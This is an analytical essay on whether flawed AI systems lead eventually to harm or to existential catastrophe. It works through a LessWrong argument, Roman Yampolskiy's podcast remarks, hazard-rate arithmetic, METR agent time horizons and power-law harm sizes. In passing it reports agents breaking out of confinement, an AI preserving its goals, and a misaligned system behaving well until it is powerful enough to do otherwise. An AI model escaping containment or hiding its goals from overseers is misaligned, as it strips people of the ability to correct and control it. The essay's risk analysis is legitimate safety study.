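# Eventual harm and eventual catastrophe in arguments about flawed AI

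## What does the argument say, and where does "harm" become "catastrophe"?

One common argument about advanced AI starts from the premise, which hardly anyone disputes, that complicated systems always have faults. A faulty system that runs for long enough will eventually do something bad. People who make this argument conclude that building a sufficiently advanced AI will end in catastrophe, and by catastrophe many of them mean human extinction.

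The argument is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, or superintelligence, a system better than every person at all of it. "Alignment" is researchers' term for the problem of making such a system's goals and behavior match what people intend. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the argument rests on general facts about engineering and the passage of time rather than on a record of how superintelligences behave.

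The argument moves very quickly from an AI system doing something bad to a catastrophe, even though there is a large gap between the two. A flaw is any way, however small, in which an AI system's goals or behaviour differ from what people intended. A harm is any bad effect of something the system does, from a deleted file to mass death.

### A version in five premises

*What are the flaws in this AGI argument?*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, sets the reasoning out about as barely as anyone could:

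1. Building an aligned AGI is a large-scale engineering task.
2. Humans have never completed a large-scale engineering task without at least one mistake.
3. An AGI with at least one mistake in its alignment is unaligned.
4. Given enough time, an unaligned AGI will do something that will "negatively impact human survival".
5. Humans wish to survive.

The conclusion is that humans should not make an AGI until one of these premises changes. The argument is useful because every step is explicit, but the poster called it imperfect and asked readers for its most important flaw, so it would be unfair to treat it as the best case anyone can make.

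The argument depends heavily on what "negatively impact human survival" means, and the phrase has at least three readings. An AGI could shorten some people's lives, as a coal-fired power station does. It could make human extinction more likely by any amount, even from one chance in a million to two in a million. Or it could cause extinction.

If the phrase only means that some people die sooner, the fourth premise is quite plausible. A flawed system in wide use for decades will probably contribute to somebody's death, as cars, drugs and bridges have. But the conclusion doesn't follow from that, because people who want to survive still build cars and bridges. If the phrase means a higher risk of extinction, the conclusion might follow, but we would first need to know how much higher the risk is and what people would give up by not building the system. The premises lead to "don't build it"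 with so little further argument only if the phrase means extinction itself.

The earlier premises can't support that reading. They establish only one mistake of unspecified size, which could be as small as a misplaced comma. Any conclusion about the size of the mistake needs a further premise.

The word "unaligned" similarly shifts in meaning one line earlier. If it means "having at least one mistake in its alignment", the third premise is true by definition, but the fourth has to cover every system with any flaw, even one that is slightly too polite. If it means "pursuing goals that humanity would not survive", the fourth premise is nearly trivial, but the third becomes a bold empirical claim that a single mistake is enough to produce such goals. The argument looks sound only if the reader switches from the first meaning to the second between the two premises.

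A commenter called 1a3orn considered this premise the most dubious of the five. Deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, is notorious for working despite mistakes. Developers accidentally leave out all kinds of things and the result still works fine. 1a3orn acknowledged arguments that human values are so fragile that getting them 0.1% wrong loses 99.9% of the value in the universe, and added that those arguments have critics too. The idea that one mistake means failure does not hold in other areas of engineering, and 1a3orn saw no reason to take it as a firm principle for AGI.

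The objection correctly shows that the argument needs an extra premise about fragility. It doesn't show that alignment tolerates flaws, because 1a3orn had in mind tolerance in performance, which developers can measure. A system's goals are harder to measure than its test scores, and a model could be robust in one respect and brittle in the other.

The poster agreed that this premise looked like the weakest and asked how much alignment would be enough. The poster then calculated that, for a 50% chance of surviving ten years alongside a superintelligence, humanity would need it to have a daily "non-failure rate" of at least 0.99981. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that humanity survives every day without a failure and goes extinct on the first day with one, even though the poster had just conceded that a mistake may not be so serious.

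On the question of how much alignment is enough, *Position Paper* (2025) argues that people should expect no more from AGI agents than from well-behaved humans and trained animals. Well-behaved humans have many flaws, so by that standard a system can contain many mistakes and still count as aligned, and the third premise is false. But the standard may not be safe for a system much more powerful than a human.

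Another reply in the thread disputed the engineering premise, on the grounds that the general project of launching satellites involved some mistakes but launching a specific satellite mostly didn't, because engineers had already made and fixed their mistakes. Developers might likewise make their mistakes on a forerunner of AGI and correct them before the final system. The poster accepted this and proposed a narrower premise, that humans never complete a large engineering task without a mistake *on the first attempt*.

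That small edit changes the argument more than it seems to. It matters only if the first attempt is also the last, a view that another commenter stated explicitly and attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. On this view, an aligned AGI is a tiny target and everyone dies if the builders miss, so they get only one attempt. Whether or not it is true, the premise that missing is fatal specifies the scale of the harm, which the original five lines did not.

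Another commenter complained that the argument ignores benefits, since an AGI might reduce other threats to human survival. How much this matters again depends on how the argument is read. If building AGI makes extinction certain, there is little left to weigh except when it happens. If it only makes some harm certain, the decision depends entirely on weighing harms against benefits, because almost any technology is certain to cause some harm.

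### The perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety and cybersecurity, has a better-known version of the argument. Lex Fridman questioned him about it on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Fridman introduced him as someone who puts the chance that AGI eventually destroys human civilisation at 99.99% or higher, and said that engineers at the leading companies tend to put it between 1% and 20%. When Fridman asked him for the probability, Yampolskiy first asked what the timeframe was, and Fridman suggested a hundred years.

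Yampolskiy then compared controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine, a physically impossible device that would run for ever without any source of energy. He said AI developers need a perpetual *safety* machine. They may do a good job with the next few models, but the systems keep improving, learning and eventually modifying themselves, and they keep encountering malicious people. To be safe, developers would have to write the most complex software ever made with zero bugs on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more.

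He justified zero by contrasting existential risks with ordinary computer security. If somebody hacks your account, you get a new password and a new credit card and move on, but with existential risks, he said, "you only get one chance".

Fridman wondered whether safety work on each successive system might add up to something. Yampolskiy answered that no system so far had been safe even at its own level of capability. There had been accidents, and he doubted there was a single large language model that nobody had pushed into doing something its developers didn't intend. Fridman's reply, "That's a big leap," is the most important objection here. He distinguished getting a system to do something unintended from getting it to do something painful, costly or destructive, and distinguished both from destruction on the scale of billions of people or all of civilisation.

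Yampolskiy said that when developers fail today, the harm is limited because current systems can cause only a certain amount of damage. If developers build systems capable of affecting all of humanity, he said, "the damage is proportionate".

This answer goes further than the LessWrong post because it identifies something that could turn a harm into a catastrophe, namely the power of the system that fails. As stated, though, it shows only that a system's capability limits how much damage it can do. Whether typical failures get worse as that limit rises, or powerful systems mostly fail in small ways and occasionally in enormous ones, is a separate empirical question. For example, a passenger aircraft can kill everyone aboard, but most of its faults are minor, such as a broken reading light.

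In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed this conversation and hundreds of others from Fridman's podcast. They used several language models in combination to split each speaker's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. In their reconstruction, Yampolskiy relies on an unstated premise that nobody has ever built a complex software system and kept it free of bugs indefinitely. This closely resembles the second line of the LessWrong post. A bug, like a mistake, can be any size, so 1a3orn's objection applies here too.

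The conclusion they extracted is also milder than Yampolskiy's reputation suggests. It is that nobody can solve the control problem for superintelligence in the long run, so nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Lacking that guarantee is a weaker condition than even the certainty of some harm. No engineer can guarantee that a given bridge will never collapse, yet plenty of bridges stand until someone takes them down. The extinction estimate needs something more, and for this the reconstructed chain relies on the premise that existential risks allow no second chance. That premise is true of existential failures, but it doesn't establish which failures are existential.

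Koçak and colleagues also compare Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a bad failure, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology carries over to failures that nobody can recover from. The last two disputes are about what happens after something goes wrong, so agreeing that something will go wrong would not settle them. The study may also explain why the step from failure to catastrophe is easy to overlook. The claim that a failure of this kind will grow into a catastrophe is causal, and speakers on the podcast left about a third of their causal claims unstated.

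Yampolskiy's wording has since become, if anything, more absolute. On 1 September 2026, he said on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification that a perpetual safety machine must never have "a single slip up", no matter how advanced the AI becomes, how far it improves itself or who hacks it. He cited an incident that summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their confinement, as evidence that he and his colleagues had been right in 2012 to predict such escapes. The incident is decent evidence for that prediction, but humanity survived it, so it can't show that a single slip-up is enough to cause a catastrophe.

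Hagens asked Yampolskiy whether he had changed his 99% odds of extinction. Yampolskiy said that the number just stands for the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence. If asked for the odds of a working perpetual motion machine, he would say zero, without meaning that he had measured anything. He added that humans won't be able to control a superintelligence, and that it is then a question of time before it decides to "do something with us".

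By Yampolskiy's own account, the famous percentage measures his confidence that control will be lost. He then links that loss to extinction through the open-ended phrase "negatively impact human survival". He also thinks an uncontrolled system might do things other than kill people. Speaking with Fridman, he listed a world in which people wish they were dead, one in which they have lost all sense of purpose, and one in which they live safely but have no say over anything, like animals in a zoo.

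### Size and permanence

Two separate properties of a harm are in play in all of this: how big it is, and whether anyone can repair it.

A severity threshold is the level of harm above which an event counts as a catastrophe. The word "catastrophe" means little until someone specifies that threshold. If it is a million deaths, any event that kills more than a million people is a catastrophe, whether or not the survivors rebuild. Permanence is separate from size, so a harm of any size is irreversible if no realistic later effort could undo it.

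An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The second part of this definition follows the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Under this definition, an event can be existential without killing anyone, and a catastrophe that kills a billion people is not existential if the survivors can recover.

Writers on AI don't always distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones. *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence, first separates risks that might "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people from existential risks, then openly uses "xrisk" for both except where the difference matters to the argument. It explains that a catastrophe could lead to extinction by setting off war, a breakdown of infrastructure or ecological collapse. That is a fair reason to study the two together, but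 it is also a claim about how one leads to the other, and using one term for both makes that claim hard to see.

Harm can be small or large, and temporary or permanent, which gives four kinds. The examples are hypothetical, but versions of the hacked account, the lost book and the power cut come up in Yampolskiy's conversation with Fridman.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Small | An AI agent breaks into one person's bank account; the bank refunds the money and issues a new card. | An AI agent deletes the only copy of an unpublished book. |
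| Large | An AI system shuts down a country's power grid; engineers restore it within days. | An AI system kills everyone. |

A national blackout belongs in the large and reversible cell even though it would kill people, for example in hospitals, and their deaths could not be reversed. The country could restore power, which would also end the danger of the blackout leading to worse failures. Whether a harm is reversible therefore depends on whether one is describing a person's life or a society's condition, and arguments about the survival of humanity are about society's condition. The large and irreversible cell also includes harms that are not existential catastrophes. If an AI system killed two million people, that harm would belong there, but humanity would still have its future.

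Yampolskiy's contrast with cybersecurity compares opposite corners of the table. The hacked account is a small, reversible harm, while extinction is as large and irreversible as a harm can be. Because the comparison changes both size and reversibility, it makes "no second chance" sound like a feature of powerful AI in general. This is less obvious from the other two cells, where the harm is either irreversible or large, but not both. The lost book allows no second chance but doesn't threaten civilisation, and the blackout threatens a great many people even though engineers get a second chance at the grid.

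The wide definition of existential catastrophe offers Yampolskiy another route. If humans permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and that loss by itself removes most of what humanity could have become, then the loss of control is the existential catastrophe, and he needs no further step from harm to catastrophe. Life in the zoo might qualify. But this replaces an argument about bugs and time with one about what humanity would lose by permanently losing control. That depends on what the system in control does with people, which Yampolskiy says nobody can predict.

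### The two claims, stated exactly

An event is eventual if its probability approaches one as time passes without limit. Let $H_t$ stand for "at least one harm occurs by time $t$", and $X_t$ for "at least one existential catastrophe occurs by time $t$". The claim of eventual harm is

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} P(H_t) = 1,$$

and the claim of eventual existential catastrophe is

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} P(X_t) = 1.$$

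Every existential catastrophe is a harm, so any history that contains an existential catastrophe by time $t$ also contains a harm by time $t$. Therefore $P(X_t) \le P(H_t) \le 1$ for every $t$. If $P(X_t)$ tends to 1 over time, $P(H_t)$ does too, so eventual existential catastrophe entails eventual harm.

The converse doesn't hold, because a lower bound on $P(H_t)$ puts no lower bound on $P(X_t)$. Suppose an AI bookkeeper can only file invoices, and misfiles one every so often for as long as it runs. The probability that it causes at least one harm goes to one, but the probability that it causes an existential catastrophe stays at zero.

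Nobody worries about the bookkeeper, so suppose instead that the system is a superintelligence. Suppose also, with made-up numbers, that there is a 90% chance that people can contain every failure before it becomes existential, and a 10% chance that some failure eventually gets past them. Harms happen in both cases, so the probability of harm still goes to one. The probability of existential catastrophe rises towards 10% but never exceeds it, however long the system runs. The 10% could be replaced with any figure from zero to 100%, and eventual harm would be just as certain, so proving eventual harm does not help determine which figure is right.

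An added assumption, or linking premise, can close the gap between eventual harm and eventual catastrophe. For instance, if harms recur forever and each has the same fixed chance of being existential, whatever happened before, then one will eventually be existential, even if that chance is tiny. This is a strong assumption, because the claim of eventual harm implies only one harm and because a fixed chance leaves no room for people to learn from the early ones. The LessWrong post contains no such premise. Yampolskiy's nearest equivalent is the remark that damage is proportionate to capability.

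## Does a small chance of failure become a certainty over time?

The claim of eventual harm rests on some familiar arithmetic. Suppose an AI system has a chance $p$ of failing on any given day, and one day's result has no bearing on the next. The system gets through one day with probability $1-p$, through two days with probability $(1-p)^2$, and through $n$ days with probability $(1-p)^n$. Having at least one failure is the opposite of having none, so

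$$P(\text{at least one failure in } n \text{ days}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is above zero, $(1-p)^n$ shrinks towards zero as the days go by and the probability of a failure approaches one. At 1% a day, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 100 days and 99.996% after 1,000. (Multiplying 1% by 100 days would give 100%, which is too high because it counts a history with three failures three times.)

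The daily success rate of 0.99981 in *What are the flaws in this AGI argument?* comes from running this formula backwards. If $x$ is the daily success rate, an even chance of ten years without a failure requires

$$x^{365.25 \times 10} = 0.5.$$

If a system has a constant daily risk of failure and an even chance of running for ten years without one, that risk is about 1 in 5,270 each day, or 6.7% each year. The chance of no failure halves with every further decade, to 25% after twenty years and about 0.1% after a century. An even chance of a century without failure would require a daily risk of about 1 in 52,700, and a 99% chance would require about 1 in 3.6 million.

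The formula works for any kind of failure, but each kind needs its own $p$.

Even with the right $p$, the certainty of eventual failure depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false. The system has to run for ever. Its daily risk has to stay above some fixed positive level rather than fall towards zero. And each day's outcome has to be independent of the others, rather than all of them depending on a single hidden fact about the system.

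### Systems that stop

If the operators of a system with the poster's failure rate retire it after three years, the chance that it ever fails is about 19%. If they retire it at a random time, after five years on average, the chance is about 26%. Neither figure grows afterwards, because a retired system can't fail.

This doesn't help much if a new system replaces each retired one. People may well keep running advanced AI of some kind for as long as there are people, so the assumption of endless running is fairly plausible for AI as a whole, though implausible for a single model. But then $p$ is no longer one number, because each new system has its own chance of failing, which could be higher or lower than the last one's.

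A failure that is certain given endless time can also be very far off. At a daily risk of one in a billion, the chance of failure takes about 1.9 million years to reach 50%. Yampolskiy's question to Fridman about the timeframe was therefore a good one.

### Risks that keep falling

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If $h_i$ is the hazard in year $i$, the probability of getting through $n$ years without a failure is

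$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

This product goes to zero even if the hazards are unequal, as long as none of them ever drops below some fixed positive number, even one in a million. The argument from repeated chance depends on that floor, which is a stronger condition than failure always being possible.

Three imaginary systems illustrate the difference. The first has the poster's constant 6.7% annual risk. In the second, the risk in year $n$ is $1/(n+1)$, or $1/2, 1/3, 1/4$ and so on. In the third, it is $1/(n+1)^2$, or $1/4, 1/9, 1/16$ and so on. In all three, each year's outcome is independent of the others.

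| Chance of no failure after | Constant 6.7% a year | $1/(n+1)$ in year $n$ | $1/(n+1)^2$ in year $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 93% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 years | 50% | 9% | 55% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 years | practically 0 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

Both falling risks approach zero. If the risk in year $n$ is $1/(n+1)$, the chance of surviving $n$ years is also $1/(n+1)$, which goes to zero, so failure is still certain eventually. If the risk is $1/(n+1)^2$, the chance of surviving falls towards one half, so there is an even chance that failure never happens, even though every year carries some risk.

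For independent periods, each with a chance of failure $p_i$ below one, the probability of never failing is above zero exactly when the sum $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + \cdots$ is finite. This follows from the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, but there is also a short direct proof. Since $1-p_i \le e^{-p_i}$, the chance of surviving $n$ periods is at most $e^{-(p_1+\cdots+p_n)}$, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then after some point the remaining chances add up to less than one half, so the chance of surviving every later period is above one half. The chance of reaching that point is also positive, because there are only finitely many periods before it and none is certain to bring failure. The chance of never failing is the product of these two chances, so it is positive.

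People sometimes say that whatever can happen eventually will, given enough chances, unless something stops it. The $1/(n+1)^2$ system is a counterexample to the first half of that sentence, and the claim depends almost entirely on the exception. Something can keep an event from becoming certain without making it impossible, by reducing the risk fast enough. For example, if developers start with a 1% annual risk of failure and reduce it by a tenth every year, the total chance of failure over all future time is under 10%.

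It's an open question whether anyone will manage that with advanced AI. Developers fix the faults they find, which lowers the risk, but they also give newer systems more power and more freedom to act, which may raise it. Yampolskiy's point that AI systems never stop changing is best read as a reasonable case for a floor under the risk. But that floor is a claim about the future of AI safety, and multiplying probabilities can't establish it. Past performance wouldn't settle it either, because the constant-risk system looks much the best of the three after one year and is by far the worst after a thousand.

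A finite sum isn't necessarily good news either. An even chance of catastrophe is intolerable whether or not it ever rises to certainty.

### Risks settled when the system is built

Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers have built a fatal flaw into a system, and an 80% chance that they haven't. If the flaw is there, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing the fatal failure. If it isn't, the system never fails in that way. The chance of a fatal failure within $n$ days is then

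$$0.2 \times (1-0.999^n),$$

which rises towards 20% and stops. Nobody can reach 100% by waiting, because in four cases out of five there is nothing to wait for.

This system has a 0.2 × 0.001 chance of failing on its first day, or 1 in 5,000, which is nearly the same as the daily risk in the poster's calculation. But its long-run risk is very different from that of a system with an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of failing every day.

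| Chance of fatal failure within | Fresh 1-in-5,000 chance each day | 20% chance of a built-in fatal flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1 year | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| 10 years | 52% | 19.5% |
| 100 years | 99.9% | 20% |

After a year, the two systems are hard to tell apart, even for someone watching a hundred such systems. After a century, one has almost certainly failed, while the other has an 80% chance of still running.

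In the flawed-or-not case the hazard rate also falls over time, even though the system itself doesn't change, because each day without a failure gives the observer a little more evidence that the flaw was never there. After ten years without a failure, the probability that the system is sound has risen from 80% to 99.4%, and the hazard for the following day has fallen from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 156,000.

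The LessWrong post is closer to this picture than to daily draws. Its premises concern a mistake people make while building the AGI, which is either present or absent when the system starts. The poster's daily rate makes sense as the rate at which an existing mistake shows up, so it should apply only in cases where such a mistake exists.

The 80% stands only for the absence of a fatal flaw, so a defender of the argument can't dismiss it by saying that every complex system has some flaw. A better reply is that "never fails in that way" is a demanding assumption. If even the sound systems carry a constant fatal risk of one in a billion per day, the long-run chance of fatal failure goes back to 100%. But four-fifths of that danger lies millions of years in the future, where it gives people alive now very little reason to act.

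Hidden facts can link failures across copies of a system as well as across days. Suppose a thousand copies of one model each have a 1% chance of a particular failure. If the failures are independent, at least one is almost certain. If they all depend on whether the shared model has a specific flaw, the chance of any failure is still 1%, but all thousand copies would fail together. Shared flaws therefore make it less likely that any copy fails, but more likely that many fail at once. This weakens the case for eventual harm but gives more reason to worry about large harms.

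### One-time and compounding risk

Two commenters on an online forum argued over which of these pictures fits a powerful AI. One held that the risk is "one-time, not compounding over time". In this commenter's view, an AI with great influence might kill you, but if it doesn't, you will probably live a long and healthy life. The commenter argued that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep that goal, since it is less likely to achieve it if it later wants something else, so its motives wouldn't keep changing at random.

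The other commenter thought the risk could compound in several ways. An AGI might upgrade itself or design a more advanced successor. It would then face the alignment problem itself and could make mistakes, as its human designers did. It might also behave well in nearly every situation until a problem far outside its experience permanently broke its alignment, and nobody would know in advance which problem would do that. Failure could also happen by chance. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and then pick one at random according to those probabilities, so a disastrous strategy might always keep some minute probability.

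These mechanisms are all possible, but they don't compound equally. Self-modification adds a risk with each generation, so the sum rule applies. If the chance of a fatal mistake is 1% for the first upgrade and halves each time, because better systems are better at checking their successors, the total over endlessly many upgrades is about 2%. If checking gets harder as the systems get more complicated, the chances may never shrink, and their sum would grow without limit. An AI that is trying to preserve its goals at least has a reason to check carefully, which supports the first commenter. But careful checking would also preserve any goals that were wrong from the start.

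Whether a system has a rare trigger is mostly a hidden fact, so the calculation looks like the 20% example. The complication is that a changing world keeps putting the system in situations it has never encountered. The risk from rare triggers compounds only while new situations keep arriving and some of them are dangerous.

Random sampling comes closest to putting a true floor under the chance of failure, since the model draws afresh every time, but that floor may be extremely low. If a disaster takes three separate choices, each with a probability of one in a million, the chance of all three is one in $10^{18}$. The chance is higher if one bad choice makes the next more likely, as it could when a model conditions on its own earlier output. However, developers can set the probability of very low-scoring options to exactly zero, which removes this source of risk unless the bad strategy scores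 well.

The second commenter also pointed out that the consequences of a one-time failure might not be visible straight away, which weakens the inference from quiet days. If a flaw would show itself at random, it becomes less likely to exist the longer nothing happens. But if a badly aligned system would behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise, a quiet decade is about as likely with the flaw as without it, so the probability that the flaw exists stays near 20%.

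In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which come from being in a certain condition, from step risks (also called transition risks), which come from moving into a new one. Asteroids are a state risk. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. A step risk depends on how the transition goes and doesn't accumulate just because time passes afterwards.

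In these terms, the first commenter treats the arrival of powerful AI as a step, and Yampolskiy treats living alongside it as a state. The distinction can depend on what counts as a single step. If every new generation of AI is a risky transition and the generations never end, the steps together form a permanent state, and the total risk again depends on whether the successive risks have a finite sum.

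Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, likewise distinguish state risk from transition risk in studying how technological progress affects human survival. They start from a widespread claim that humanity is living through a once-in-history "time of perils" that will end with civilisation either becoming stable or perishing. People who hold this view must think the hazard eventually falls fast enough for its sum over time to be finite, because if it only levelled off at a lower rate, the time of perils would never end.

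### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

The hazard rates so far have been invented. Researchers have tried to measure something like them in one setting, the performance of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) on longer and longer jobs.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, gave agents tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and defined each task's length as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes.

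Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a very simple explanation for why success falls off with length. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate would then decay as a radioactive substance does, with the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ as its half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Agents are highly reliable only on very short tasks. To succeed 99% of the time, an agent needs tasks about a seventieth as long as its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For an agent with a 59-minute half-life, that's under a minute.

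Ord thought the pattern might arise because a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He was tentative about this, and said nobody knew whether the model would hold outside METR's tasks.

The constant-hazard model fit the data only roughly from the start. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that it was four to six times shorter. Human performance didn't fit the model well either. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard, that rate should have dropped to about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%.

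In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which one can write as

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

The hazard is constant if $k=1$, falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below one, and rises if $k$ is above one. The estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and every model's was significantly below one. Agents with $k$ below one do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. At ten times the horizon, a constant hazard gives a success rate of 0.1%, while $k=0.6$ gives about 6%.

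This falling hazard still has an infinite total, since $(t/T_{50})^k$ grows without limit for any positive $k$. If the curve held at all task lengths, the chance of success would still approach zero as tasks got longer, only more slowly. This matches the $1/(n+1)$ case, not the $1/(n+1)^2$ case.

The hazard may also not fall at all. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half, with a constant hazard in both. Its average success drops from 100% to 75% as task length rises from zero to 10 minutes, but by less than half a percentage point between 100 and 110 minutes, because at 100 minutes it already fails nearly all the tasks with the shorter half-life. The hazard appears to fall steeply only because the two kinds of task are averaged together. Ord warned about this in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

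Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the problem is general. An S-shaped horizon curve of the kind METR fits, unless it is too steep, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, with rates that differ between tasks, or even from tasks in which the hazard rises. No amount of further data on single runs would show which explanation is correct.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as the task goes on. If the hazard is constant, getting through two separate 30-minute runs is exactly as hard as getting through one 60-minute run of equal difficulty. If it falls during a task, the two short runs are harder because the agent faces the dangerous opening minutes twice, and if it rises, the long run is harder. Zhao compared how often agents in METR's data succeeded once and twice, and found no model with a clearly falling hazard.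 The comparison suggested a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data release and for three of five models in the newer one. But when Zhao kept only tasks that humans had been timed on, it suggested a rising hazard for none of ten models.

The result depends on assumptions that these data can't test, such as that a 30-minute task behaves like the first half of a 60-minute one. If it doesn't, the apparent rise may mean only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Ord therefore seems to have changed his mind too soon, but the constant half-life hasn't been confirmed either.

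This work measures whether agents complete tasks, not whether they cause harm. An agent can fail METR's test harmlessly by giving up on a bug, and it can succeed at a harmful task, such as breaking into a hospital's records for a criminal. The time in these curves is also how long a single task takes a human, and it restarts with each task, so a one-hour half-life can't be used to estimate what an agent is likely to do over a year in service. For that, researchers would have to count harmful events per day of use and record how bad each one was.

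## How much longer does a catastrophe take than a first harm?

Suppose researchers did keep such a record for an AI system. They could estimate how often it causes a catastrophe by multiplying the rate at which it causes harms by the share of those harms that exceed the severity threshold. If the system causes $r$ harms a year on average, and a share $s$ of them are catastrophes, then

$$\text{catastrophes per year} = r \times s.$$

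The average wait for a catastrophe is therefore $1/s$ times the average wait for a first harm, if the rate and the share stay constant and the sizes of the harms are independent of one another.

The LessWrong poster's hypothetical superintelligence has a 50% chance of at least one failure in ten years, and in the poster's arithmetic, any failure means extinction. If only one failure in 1,000 were unrecoverable, the ten-year risk of an unrecoverable failure would be about 0.07%. A 50% chance of no failure in ten years corresponds to an average of 0.69 failures (because $e^{-0.69} \approx 0.5$), and so to an average of 0.00069 unrecoverable ones. The risk is slightly higher than 0.05% (50% divided by 1,000) because the system could fail several times in ten years, and any of those failures could be unrecoverable. The median wait would be ten years for a failure and 10,000 years for an unrecoverable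 one. For the ten-year risk of an unrecoverable failure to reach 50%, the system would have to fail about 69 times a year.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) likewise models AI losses with one variable for how often bad events happen and another for how large each loss is. It is hard to estimate $s$, the share of harms that kill millions of people. No AI system has caused such a harm, so any estimate has to come from theory or from extrapolating from smaller harms.

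### How quickly large harms thin out

Many quantities cluster around a typical value. Even the most extreme adult heights, for example, are only about a factor of two from the average. City populations don't cluster this way. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, note that the average American city, town or village had 8,226 people in 2000, a nearly useless figure because so many Americans live in places hundreds or thousands of times larger.

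City populations are a standard example of a power law. If the sizes of harms follow a power law, the share of harms at least as large as $x$ is

$$P(\text{size} \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-a},$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the smallest harm to which the law applies and $a$ is the exponent. Every tenfold increase in size divides the frequency by the same number, $10^a$, however large the harm already is. With an exponent of 1, harms of at least 1,000 deaths are a tenth as common as harms of at least 100, and harms of at least a million are a tenth as common as harms of at least 100,000. A low exponent means a heavy tail, in which very large events are rare but not negligible.

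The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), imagines that American heights follow a power law with the same average as now. Nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

The wait for a catastrophe depends heavily on the exponent. For example, a system might cause one harm a month on average, with the severity threshold set at a million times the smallest harm.

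| Distribution of harm sizes | Share above the threshold | Median wait for a catastrophe | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 58 years | 70% |
| Power law, exponent 1 | 1 in a million | 58,000 years | 0.12% |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 1 in a trillion | 58 billion years | about 1 in 800 million |
| Any distribution capped below the threshold | none | it never comes | 0 |

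The median wait for the first harm is three weeks in every row. In the three power-law rows, a catastrophe also happens eventually, but with an exponent of 2 the median wait for it is about four times the present age of the universe.

In some distributions, the share of very large harms falls faster with size than in any power law. *Dark Speculation* considers the exponential distribution as one of the simplest possibilities. Under it, the share of harms more than 100 times the average size is $e^{-100}$, or about 4 in $10^{44}$. For a power law with an exponent of 2, the share is 1 in 40,000.

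The wait also depends on the threshold for catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population. If the smallest harm affects one person, a catastrophe is roughly 800 million times that size, and the median wait with an exponent of 0.5 is about 1,600 years instead of 58.

Every real distribution of harm has a cap, because no event can kill more people than there are. If the cap is below the threshold for catastrophe, a catastrophe can't happen. The cap is clearly below the threshold for the invoice-filing bookkeeper, but it may not be for a system that controls weapons or laboratories, and a system that keeps gaining power might raise its own cap.

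### Why small harms are a poor guide to the exponent

The exponent seems easy to estimate from small harms. The share of harms at least ten times as large as the smallest is 32% if the exponent is 0.5, 10% if it is 1, and 1% if it is 2, so a few dozen harms would usually be enough to tell 0.5 from 2.

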